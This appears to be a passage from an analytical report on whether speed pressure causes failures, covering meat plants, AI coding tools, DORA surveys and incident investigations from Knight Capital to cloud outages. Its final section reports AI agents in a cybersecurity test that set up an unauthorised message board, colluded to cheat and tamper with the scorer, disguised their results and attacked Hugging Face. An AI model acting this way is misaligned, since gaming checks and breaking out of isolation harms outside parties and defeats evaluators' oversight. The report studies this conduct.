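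On a line running at 140 chickens a minute, seven workers handle 20 each per minute. If the line speeds up to 175 with the same seven workers, each handles 25. With nine workers, each handles just over 19, slightly fewer than before the speedup.

Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, surveyed or measured 1,047 workers at 11 chicken plants whose lines ran at 140 to 175 birds a minute. They scored the risk to each worker's hands and arms by comparing the effort and repetition in the job with a recommended limit. Of the workers they evaluated, 81 percent scored above the limit. Scores rose with the number of pieces each person handled but were no higher at plants with faster lines, partly because those plants put more people on the job or slowed the line at particular stations.

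The risk score is a prediction based on how people move, not a count of injuries. Because it includes repetition, it will tend to rise almost automatically with pieces per minute. When asked about pain, 40 percent of workers reported moderate or severe pain from work in the past year, but the share did not vary with line speed or pieces per worker. People in pain may move to slower jobs or leave, which would hide an effect. Of those in pain, 44 percent had not told a supervisor or the plant's nurse, so the plants' own injury records would have missed many of them.

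The pork study has a better design because it observed the same plants at two speeds. For *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025) spent several days at each of six plants with the line running at 1,106 hogs an hour, and several more with it running up to 300 an hour faster. The plants could change their staffing between the two speeds. At the higher speed, the risk score rose significantly at one plant, fell significantly at another and did not change significantly at the other four. The plant where it fell had the fewest pieces per worker in most areas.

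Each extra piece per minute raised a worker's odds of being above the recommended limit by 7 percent, so ten extra pieces a minute would nearly double the odds (1.07¹⁰ = 1.97). Pain also increased with line speed, unlike in the chicken plants. The odds of moderate or severe pain were 31 percent higher for each additional 100 hogs an hour. An increase of 300 hogs an hour would multiply the odds by 2.25, enough to raise the share of workers in pain from 30 to 49 percent. This result is weaker than it looks, because a question about the past 12 months cannot separate a few days at one speed from a few at another. It effectively compares six plants, which may differ in other ways.

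People have drawn opposite lessons from these studies. The industry's trade body titled its response *Independent Study Finds No Correlation between Poultry Evisceration Line Speed and Worker Safety*. RFD-TV's *Ag Sec. Rollins takes new actions to reduce burdens* reports the Agriculture Secretary's claim that studies have proven no link between processing speeds and injuries. For pork this is wrong, since one plant became riskier and reported pain rose. For chicken it leaves out the role of staffing. The Department of Labor's *Statement from Acting Labor Secretary on USDA study's worker safety data* (2025) is closer to the evidence, saying that more workers on the line could offset the added risk. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* say that the plants in the study were fully staffed and that most plants are not. If so,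 the results show what is possible on a fully staffed fast line rather than what is typical.

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for plants that joined a new inspection system (FSIS, *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System*, 2026). A union sued, and a court restored the limit because the department had not considered comments about worker safety, according to the Western Livestock Journal. Six large plants have run faster than the limit under waivers since 2022. In February 2026 FSIS proposed to abolish the limit again and to let chicken plants run at 175 birds a minute, up from a general limit of 140. Inspectors could still slow a chicken line that ran too fast for them to examine each carcass (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, 2026), which protects people who eat the chicken.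 Protection for workers would depend on whether each plant added staff when it sped up its line, and a plant that is short of workers may want a faster line to get more from the ones it has.

### Earnings targets and injuries

In the warehouses and slaughterhouses, the pressure reaches workers through a machine, but it can also start with the stock market. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, combined injury records from American workplaces with analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Injury rates were roughly a tenth higher when a company met or just beat its forecast than when it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably.

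A company that narrowly beats its earnings forecast is more likely than others to have strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel found signs that such companies may have increased workloads and spent less on safety. The link with injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries did more to raise the employer's insurance premiums, as one would expect if managers were weighing safety against profit.

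This resembles Madsen's finding that airlines were most at risk near their profit targets. Both studies are observational, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. Some companies will have just beaten the forecast by luck, which would make the measured effect too small. Others may have been growing fast and hiring inexperienced people, which would make it too large. Cutting a training budget is deliberate but need not break any rule, so the study is better evidence for Rasmussen's slow drift towards the boundary than for corner-cutting in the strict sense.

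### Full factories and car recalls

In *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, Shah, Ball and Netessine (2017) studied car recalls caused by manufacturing faults rather than design faults. They found that these recalls were more common after a plant had been running at high utilisation, with output close to or above its normal capacity.

A car plant can raise its utilisation without raising its pace, by adding shifts and weekend work while the line moves no faster. But it loses slack, such as the idle hours in which technicians service the tools or staff correct a batch of badly fitted parts. The reviewer in the queue model had the same problem, and Perrow would call the full plant more tightly coupled.

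Recalls are useful data because manufacturers have to announce them, and because the plant's own checks should have caught many of the faults. But they come months or years after the work, and their number depends on detection as well as on defects. A plant usually runs at full capacity because its cars sell well. With more of those cars on the road, someone is more likely to notice a fault that affects one in 50,000, so some of the increase in recalls could reflect better detection. Recall records also don't distinguish a faulty bolt that an inspector knowingly passed from one that nobody saw.

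### Whether safety gains are spent on pace

Several of these results fit one pattern, in which a machine removes a hazard and managers use part of the safety gain to make people work faster. This is a version of Woods's law of stretched systems, but injury records make it possible to measure how much of the gain is lost. Workers are safer overall only if the pace rises by a smaller factor than the risk per item falls.

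If robots doubled the pick rate at Amazon, the risk per item picked would fall by a factor of 3.3 for severe injuries but only 1.13 for non-severe ones. Because workers would pick twice as many items in the same time, their hourly risk of severe injury would still fall, but their risk of non-severe injury would rise. This makes sense if severe injuries come mostly from falls and heavy loads, which the robots reduce, and minor ones from repetition, which they increase.

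The other evidence fits this pattern less well. Gihleb and colleagues found fewer injuries overall in areas with more robots, so any increase in pace there did not cancel the safety gain. One pork plant ran faster at lower risk. The earnings and recall studies did not involve new machines that removed a hazard, so they are relevant only to what happens when a company uses up its slack.

A proper test of whether pace causes the injuries would need records of both for each worker, before and after the machines arrive. The best test would be for a company to install the same robots at many sites, keep the old quota at a randomly chosen half, and raise it at the rest. If strains rose only where the quota rose, pace would be the cause. If they rose everywhere, the more likely cause would be standing in one place and repeating one movement, and a lower quota would not be enough to prevent them.

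Amazon may unintentionally provide a rougher test. In GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon's warehouses more efficient*, the company says it aims to have machines pick up, sort and box goods automatically. Where robots take over picking, the extra strains among pickers should disappear. If managers then speed up the remaining packers or loaders, the strains should reappear at the next station.

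## Failure rates in software delivery with and without AI tools

Software teams now have the warehouse's problem of a fast station feeding slower ones. AI tools can write code in minutes, but the code must go through several more steps before it reaches users. A developer opens a pull request to propose an edit to the program. Automated tests run on the new version, and a colleague reads the edit and approves it or asks for corrections. The developer then merges the edit into the main version, and the team deploys that version by installing it on the computers that serve customers.

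Most figures on how often software delivery fails come from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) measures throughput by how often a team deploys, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment. It measures delivery instability by the change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, which is the share that are unplanned and made because of an incident. DORA used four measures instead of five until 2025, as Harvey (2025) notes in *DORA 2025*.

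The change fail rate measures failures per deployment, so a team that deploys daily can have a lower rate than one that deploys monthly and still have more failures in a year. Both kinds of team are common. In 2025, 16 percent of DORA's respondents deployed several times a day, and 24 percent deployed once a month or less.

### Fast teams that fail less

Before AI tools arrived, DORA was best known for finding that teams that shipped faster also failed less. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls that the 2013 research made several deployments a day look sensible, and that reliability seemed to require small, frequent deployments. DORA sorted teams in the 2025 survey into seven groups. Two of them, each with 20 percent of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability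 is "a myth".

The survey shows that a fast team can be reliable, but it can't show that a team can speed up without becoming less reliable. In the hypothetical example below, both teams fail twice as often per deployment when they speed up.

| Team | Change fail rate if it deploys weekly | Change fail rate if it deploys daily |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough automated tests | 2% | 4% |
| Few automated tests | 10% | 20% |

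The well-tested team can safely deploy daily, and the other team probably stays with weekly releases. A survey would then show that the faster team fails 4 percent of the time and the slower one 10 percent, and speed would appear to improve reliability. One of DORA's groups, with 15 percent of respondents, is also slow and stable. DORA cites another group as proof that speed without stability is dangerous, but describes that group as having low throughput.

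Studying one product before and after a change of pace avoids comparing good teams with bad ones. In 2012 Khomh and colleagues did this for the web browser Firefox, which had switched the year before from infrequent large releases to one every six weeks. They found that users did not encounter significantly more bugs after a release and that developers fixed bugs faster, as the argument for small, frequent changes predicts. But the rapid releases crashed sooner after users started them, so the faster pace may have done some harm. The study covers only Firefox and has no comparison group, and the developers changed other things besides the release schedule in those two years.

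### AI use in the DORA surveys

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in throughput and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. The instability figure does not mean that 7.2 more deployments in every 100 failed. Since throughput fell, faster delivery is unlikely to explain the extra instability.

TechTarget's *Google DORA* puts the number of respondents that year at 3,000. Nearly 5,000 people responded in the summer of 2025, and 90 percent of them used AI at work. Their median use was two hours a day, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). This time, people who relied more on AI reported higher throughput, but they still reported more instability.

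These associations are small. DORA expresses them in standard deviations, and its chart of ten outcomes ends at 0.2. At 0.2, someone whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would score higher than about 58 percent of otherwise similar people with average use, rather than the 50 percent expected with no association.

DORA thinks throughput improved because the tools got better and people learned when to use them. This is plausible, but the two surveys can't establish it because different people answered each year, and in 2025 DORA used a new measure of AI adoption and reported the results in different units.

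A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether AI adoption or the outcome came first. DORA adjusts only for the differences in people's traits, environment and processes that it asked about. It notes that the results are comparisons rather than effects, although its summary says that AI adoption "now improves" throughput. Its measure of adoption also combines reliance on AI, frequency of use and trust. People whose projects are going well may trust their tools more, which would make AI look helpful even if it had no effect. The instability result is more believable than the throughput result because this bias should have made heavy users report less instability, but they reported more. Google also sells AI models that write code, so it had no commercial reason to want a finding of greater instability.

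Self-reports also introduce errors. DORA asks respondents about their own AI use but about failures in an application that their whole team maintains, so a heavy AI user may be reporting a colleague's mistakes. People also misjudge their own speed. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19 percent, though they believed they had become 20 percent more efficient.

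DORA looked for evidence that instability did less harm where people used more AI and found none. Unstable teams still had worse products and more burnout. The finding doesn't support some engineers' argument that extra failures don't matter if AI also helps a team repair them quickly.

Interviews accompanying the survey suggest that speed pressure has risen along with AI use. One interviewee said stakeholders now expected more work in less time and leaders had set a hard deadline. DORA found no link between AI use and burnout, and suggests that some organisations have responded to the extra capacity by demanding more output. Woods's law of stretched systems predicts this response, though a few interviews can't show how common it is.

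*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA cancelled its 2026 survey in September in favour of interviews and observation. In December 2025, DORA was still promising the survey on its website. Circei runs a company that sells engineering analytics and openly hopes to fill the gap.

DORA published *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating the financial return. DORA expects most organisations to become less productive and less stable for a time after they adopt AI, partly because of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, the guide's sample calculator raises an imaginary firm's change fail rate from 5 to 6 percent after it adopts AI, which costs the firm $344,000 in downtime. This increase is an assumption, not a measurement, and users of the calculator should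 replace it with their own data.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used records of code rather than opinions to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can edit many files and run commands. Cursor users often save a file of instructions for the agent alongside their code, so the researchers dated each project's adoption from the first appearance of that file. They found 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

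For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that did not adopt it in that period but used the same programming language and had been similarly active over the previous six months. They then applied a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among adopters − change among comparison projects

If adopters go from 1,000 new lines of code a month to 1,500 while the comparison projects go from 1,000 to 1,200, the method attributes 300 of the adopters' 500 extra lines to Cursor and the other 200 to whatever made all the projects grow. This is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Nobody can verify that directly, but their trends did not differ significantly in the months before adoption.

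| Measure | Average change after adoption | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% | Gone after two months |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) per month | +2.6%, not statistically significant | Brief rise at the start |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +30.3% | Lasting |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Lasting |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not statistically significant | No clear change |

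The speed gain was large at first, with three to five times as many new lines of code in the first month. The average gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 58 percent. The increases in warnings and complexity are much clearer.

Part of the contrast between the brief gain in new code and the lasting rise in warnings and complexity comes from how the researchers measured them. They counted the lines added each month, but measured total warnings and complexity across the whole program. If a team writes a lot of code for two months and then returns to its old pace, the program is still larger than before, so it has more warnings even if the new code is as good as the old.

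He and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that tracked program size, and found that Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings beyond the effect of extra code. Cursor led to more code, but the rate of warnings for a given amount of code stayed about the same. Complexity was still 9 percent higher than in comparable projects, so Cursor also seems to have produced code that is harder to follow. The two analyses are hard to reconcile because the paper lists program size among the factors the first had already adjusted for.

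He and colleagues also found that complexity and warnings slow a project down later. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300 percent to cancel Cursor's speed gain, and it rose by 42 percent. They suspect the gain faded because many developers grew frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain lasted longer in projects where people were still editing the agent's instructions, which supports this explanation.

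None of these measures includes failures that reached users. The warnings come from a program that scans code for likely faults without running it, and some are false alarms. The complexity score predicts how hard people will find the code to understand, which matters less if an AI agent does the maintenance. Half of the projects had no more than three contributors, so many probably lacked the reviewers and test teams that a company would have. Cursor's models have improved greatly since then. The study is good evidence that early adopters produced more code for their teams to check, but weaker evidence that their software failed more often.

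*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to coding agents that submit pull requests on their own. Warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 39 percent, and both stayed high. Speed rose substantially only in projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool. Projects that had already used an AI code editor gained little or no lasting speed.

Clearer instructions to the agent may limit the decline in quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links written rules for AI agents, saved with a project's code, to a smaller decline. Teams that write such rules may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The rules can't be a complete remedy, because warnings rose in the study by He and colleagues even though every Cursor project had an instruction file.

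### Figures from companies with products to sell

Many of the most repeated figures come from companies that sell tools for managing AI-written code. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, reported that developers with AI complete 21 percent more tasks and merge 98 percent more pull requests. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents these figures as the company's own earlier findings and compares them with DORA's. An online fact-check, *R0007/2026-03-20/C015* (2026), wrongly credits them to DORA's 2025 survey and rates the claim as 95 to 99 percent certain.

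The fact-check also says that DORA found no change in organisations' delivery performance, but DORA reported that both throughput and instability were higher among heavier AI users. The fact-check adds that the size of pull requests grew by 154 percent and review time rose by 91 percent. If all these averages described the same developers, each would be merging about five times as much code (1.98 times as many pull requests, each 2.54 times as large) to complete 21 percent more tasks. This is possible if AI code is very verbose, but the averages might also come from different groups. Without a stated method, readers can't tell which explanation is right, so the 91 percent can't be used as evidence that review has become slower.

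CircleCI, which sells automated testing, has better data because its computers record every test run. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), draws on more than 22 million runs from August 2026. The share of successful runs on teams' main versions had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken versions sooner. Teams were also running more checks each time, so easier tests probably do not explain the higher success rate. Yet most teams were not delivering faster.

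These figures cover one company's customers and measure failed test runs rather than failures in use. A failed run can mean that a test caught a faulty change before release, so a team could have more failed runs and fewer outages in the same month. The recovery still suggests that some of the early trouble with AI-written code was temporary, as predicted in DORA's guide.

Vendors' surveys are weaker because they rely on impressions. Atlassian, which sells project management software, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools did not get worse, so the fall probably reflects a different mix of respondents, different work or more realistic estimates. LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), a survey of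 591 engineering leaders, found that only 31 percent measured their productivity gains from AI, so most of the others can offer only an opinion.

Like the pilots' reports of hurrying, surveys of managers about whether AI-written code has caused an outage lack an exposure figure, in this case the share of all changes that AI wrote. If AI writes 80 percent of a firm's changes and those changes cause 80 percent of its outages, a manager can truthfully blame AI for most outages, even though an AI-written change is no more likely to cause one than any other change.

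### Is review the bottleneck?

The usual explanation for this is that AI sped up writing code but not reviewing or testing it. In 2024 an analyst at RedMonk suggested that the industry had sped up the wrong step. DORA's guide similarly argues that code piles up in front of manual security reviews and fragile deployment systems.

However, a bottleneck explains delay better than failure. In the queue model, if reviewers keep to the same standard, the queue grows and users get sound changes late. More deployments fail only if something else also happens, such as reviewers checking each change less carefully, changes becoming too large to understand, or code reaching users without review.

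DORA's results fit this distinction reasonably well. In 2024, heavier AI use was associated with slower delivery, as one would expect if changes were waiting in a queue. In 2025, it was associated with faster delivery and more instability, which would be consistent with more changes getting through with less scrutiny. But DORA did not measure how long reviewers spent on each change, and it acknowledges that its survey is poorly suited to explaining why throughput improved and instability did not.

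Several companies report that review is under strain. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which teams spoke of pressure on reviews. *The 2026 AI Accountability Report* (GitLab, 2026), which covered 1,528 professionals, says that work has moved from writing code to review, security, compliance and deployment. GitLab sells software for those later steps. Atlassian's survey found that engineering leaders spent more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. None of these reports gives review times before and after a team adopted AI.

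In CircleCI's logs, the number of test runs on unfinished work on a typical day rose by 40 percent between the first quarter of 2026 and August, while most teams shipped no faster. Work is therefore accumulating between the first draft and the release. The logs can't show whether it is waiting for a reviewer or for a developer who has started too many things, and Confident Commit attributes the delay to both. Automated checks increased and success rates recovered over the same period, so testing may have caught up with the faster coding while people still can't give all the new work enough attention.

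If slow checking is the problem, teams with quick, automated checks should benefit more from AI. According to Kim's foreword to DORA's report, Adidas teams that could test and release independently, with fast feedback, gained 20 to 30 percent in measures such as commits and pull requests. Teams that depended on the company's central business software had slower feedback and gained little or nothing. This example supports the explanation as it applies to speed, but it includes no failure rates. The teams also did different work, and AI may help less with old business software even when tests run quickly.

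The study of autonomous agents gives a reason to doubt that overloaded reviewers are the whole explanation. In projects that had already used an AI editor, agents brought little extra speed, so reviewers had little extra code to read, but warnings and complexity rose there too. The agents' code itself is a more likely cause than overloaded reviewers. Hiring more reviewers would help those projects only if the reviewers sent complicated code back, which would slow delivery further.

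## What investigations of single failures show

Investigations of single software failures explain how each one happened, while surveys and code records only count failures. Four questions make the investigations easier to compare. Did pace or speed pressure cause the first error? Did anyone skip a required check? Did automation spread the harm before people could act? Would a slower process have prevented it?

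### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, its software mistakenly bought and sold shares for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

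The fault lay in Knight Capital's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg afterwards. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was full.

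In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight spent several days installing the new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The marker now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

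The first sign came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw the positions piling up, but their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits. The account where the positions appeared also held shares from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new positions had come from. Engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading, because they had no procedure for when to disconnect it. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked,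 and those servers started running Power Peg too. The staff were in the position Bainbridge describes, in which operators take over late and poorly informed.

People had time to intervene before Knight's system began making bad trades, even though it then traded 1,500 times a second. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the first bad trade, but no one at Knight had the job of reading the emails.

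Once trading began, only an automatic limit could have acted quickly enough. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. If these positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

The SEC's order contains no finding that the technician or the programmers were rushed. The exchange set the start date, and the SEC approved the programme only on 3 July, which suggests a tight schedule, although Knight may have started work earlier. The order also does not describe corner-cutting in the strict sense of skipping a required step, because Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. A federal rule did require brokers to control such risks, but Knight's compliance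 staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were adequate. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under that rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

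A slower release probably would not have prevented the failure, because Knight had already spread the installation over several days and nobody compared the servers. The SEC thinks a written procedure for a simple double-check could have prevented it. But a slower router would have reduced the damage. At a hundredth of the speed, it would have made about 40,000 unwanted trades in the same 45 minutes, and if losses rose in proportion to trades, Knight would have lost less than $5 million.

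### The Boeing 737 MAX and the door plug

Like Knight's router, the MCAS flight control on the Boeing 737 MAX had no limit on how often it could repeat a mistake. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. It used one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

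MCAS could move the tailplane by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilots used a switch to correct this, MCAS could act again five seconds after they let go. Any single activation was manageable, and the Lion Air crew corrected MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The day before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tailplane, and landed safely. So a crew could intervene in time if it worked out what was happening, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

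The evidence of pressure is stronger at Boeing than at Knight. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a race against Airbus, whose new A320neo was winning over Boeing's customers. A countdown clock hung in a conference room. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorised to check designs on the regulator's behalf, 39 percent of those who answered perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to downplay a new control.

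The committee found several decisions that look like corner-cutting. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. In 2017 the company learned that a standard warning, meant to appear when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. It kept delivering the planes and planned to fix the warning in 2020. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

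A longer schedule might not have saved the two aircraft. The programme took nearly six years from launch to first delivery, and breaking the promise to Southwest would have cost just as much after eight years. Boeing was under at least as much pressure over money as over time. The original design seems to have lacked safeguards that Boeing added later. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time they indicate a stall, so the pilots can always overcome it.

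A later accident to a MAX involved no automation. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft a few minutes after take-off. Nobody was killed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had opened the panel in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets beside it. Company rules required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection, but nobody recorded it.

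The Boeing door panel is the clearest case of a skipped check among the recent failures, but the omission may not have been deliberate. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. Only one member of the door team had ever opened such a panel, and he was on holiday. Workers also told investigators that managers pushed them to work too fast. The Federal Aviation Administration evidently thought pace mattered, because it limited MAX production to 38 a month until Boeing improved its quality control. A slower line might have given someone time to ask about the missing record, but the same untrained people might equally have made the same mistake a day later.

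### Sending an update everywhere at once

CrowdStrike's failure is the best evidence for slowing down. The company sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a small file describing new signs of an attack. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many would not restart until someone deleted the file by hand.

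*External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024) explains the error. In February the company had introduced a type of file with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier files of this type caused no trouble because they did not use the last field. The July file was the first to use it, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist. An automated check should have rejected the file, but it was written as if the software supplied all 21 values.

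Nobody skipped a required check. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but sent these files to everyone at once because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. If it had sent the file to one in a hundred of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, the company would have noticed, and the other 8.4 million would have been safe. Most customers would have waited an hour longer for protection against whatever the file described. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages too.

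Microsoft had such a rule a decade earlier and did not follow it. Mackie (2014), in *Microsoft*, reports on an outage of up to 11 hours in Azure, the company's cloud service, after engineers installed a software patch across its data centres without the standard step-by-step release. Staged release can also fail when the system that controls it is defective. In a later outage described in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, a hidden defect caused the release system to skip the small test group and update every group at the same time. The defect also corrupted the records that the automatic undo function needed, so engineers had to reverse the change by hand.

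### Timing faults and automatic repairs

In October 2025 a large part of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, failed for about 14 hours. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (AWS, 2025) traces the outage to the programs that keep a database's internet addresses up to date. One program writes plans that list which addresses to publish. Three copies of a second program apply those plans independently, so the service keeps working if one copy fails. Each copy first checks that its plan is newer than the one in force.

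On 19 October one copy ran unusually slowly. It made its check, but by the time it applied its plan, another copy had published a newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with the old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the database in that region, so other programs could no longer find it.

This error occurred because the check came too early, not because of speed pressure or because a person skipped it. Slowing all the programs would not have fixed the fault, because the trouble began when one fell behind the others. Repeating the check at the time of the write would have prevented the error.

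Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but by then the programs that start new virtual machines had a huge backlog. The programs worked through it so slowly that many jobs expired unfinished and went back into the queue. This is worse than the overloaded reviewer in the queue model, because the delay itself created more work. Engineers had to hold back new requests before the queue could shrink.

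Automatic repairs made a similar outage worse in September 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes how a planned update in Sweden cleared stored data at a busy time. This raised traffic to one service to about 20 times its normal level. The servers ran out of network connections and could not reach their database. A health check marked them as faulty and restarted them, although the database was fine. Each restart left fewer servers to handle the traffic. The outage lasted almost six hours and ended 18 minutes after engineers changed the health check.

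A day later, a temporary pause that Microsoft had placed on updates to a group of network gateways caused a separate problem. When the pause expired, updates resumed at a rate far above normal and overwhelmed the system that configures the gateways. Anyone who halts an automated process, whether on an exchange or in a data centre, also has to plan how to restart it.

### A defect that waited three months

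The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 is the strongest case against blaming haste. Many customers could not reach their email from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's final report (2026) confirms that the cause was a latent defect in Windows, specific to the configuration of the gateway servers that email connections pass through.

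According to the company's preliminary report, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the defect began with a fix the company installed on those servers in July. The fix passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months. But the defect was worse on machines with more processor cores, and the tests used less powerful machines with fewer cores.

On 12 November, some gateway servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the remaining ones, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect. The preliminary report attributed the loss of nearly 14 percent of capacity to an unrelated fault, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

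When a server stopped responding, automation moved its traffic to the others. If 100 servers share traffic equally, losing 14 raises the load on each of the rest by 16 percent, and losing 80 raises it to five times the usual level. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. The automation was meant to protect the service when servers failed independently, but every server had the same defect, so moving the traffic spread a common-cause failure. Perrow would probably call this a normal accident.

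Neither report mentions a deadline or a skipped check in July. A slower release would have exposed the defect only if it had lasted more than three months, because the fix ran without trouble until the conditions coincided, so better tests would have been more useful.

The delay also made the repair harder. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, quotes a Microsoft executive who said the normal rollback methods could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. The case for small, frequent changes depends on finding faults soon after release, so it does not cover this failure.

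Microsoft now reportedly aims to deal with major outages within an hour (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage*). That is ambitious, given that its first notice to customers came about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began (Slashdot, 2026, *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures*). A fix introduced the November defect, and Knight's engineers made their problem worse while trying to solve it. Five hours of disruption to Azure in July 2026 also began with a repair to a network device, which *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) cites as a change that was meant to reduce a risk but made things worse. The one-hour target could add to the pressure on engineers to work quickly, which may make them more likely to make such changes.

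### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for 7 to 13 July.

On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task had no legitimate solution set up an unauthorised message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents had posted there, and they quickly found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 eventually used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

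In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they were acting to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They mistakenly believed the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and spent days trying to make their results look legitimate. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Greenblatt mentions no deadline, but the agents had an unsolvable task and a score to win, the conditions under which agents in experiments most often broke rules.

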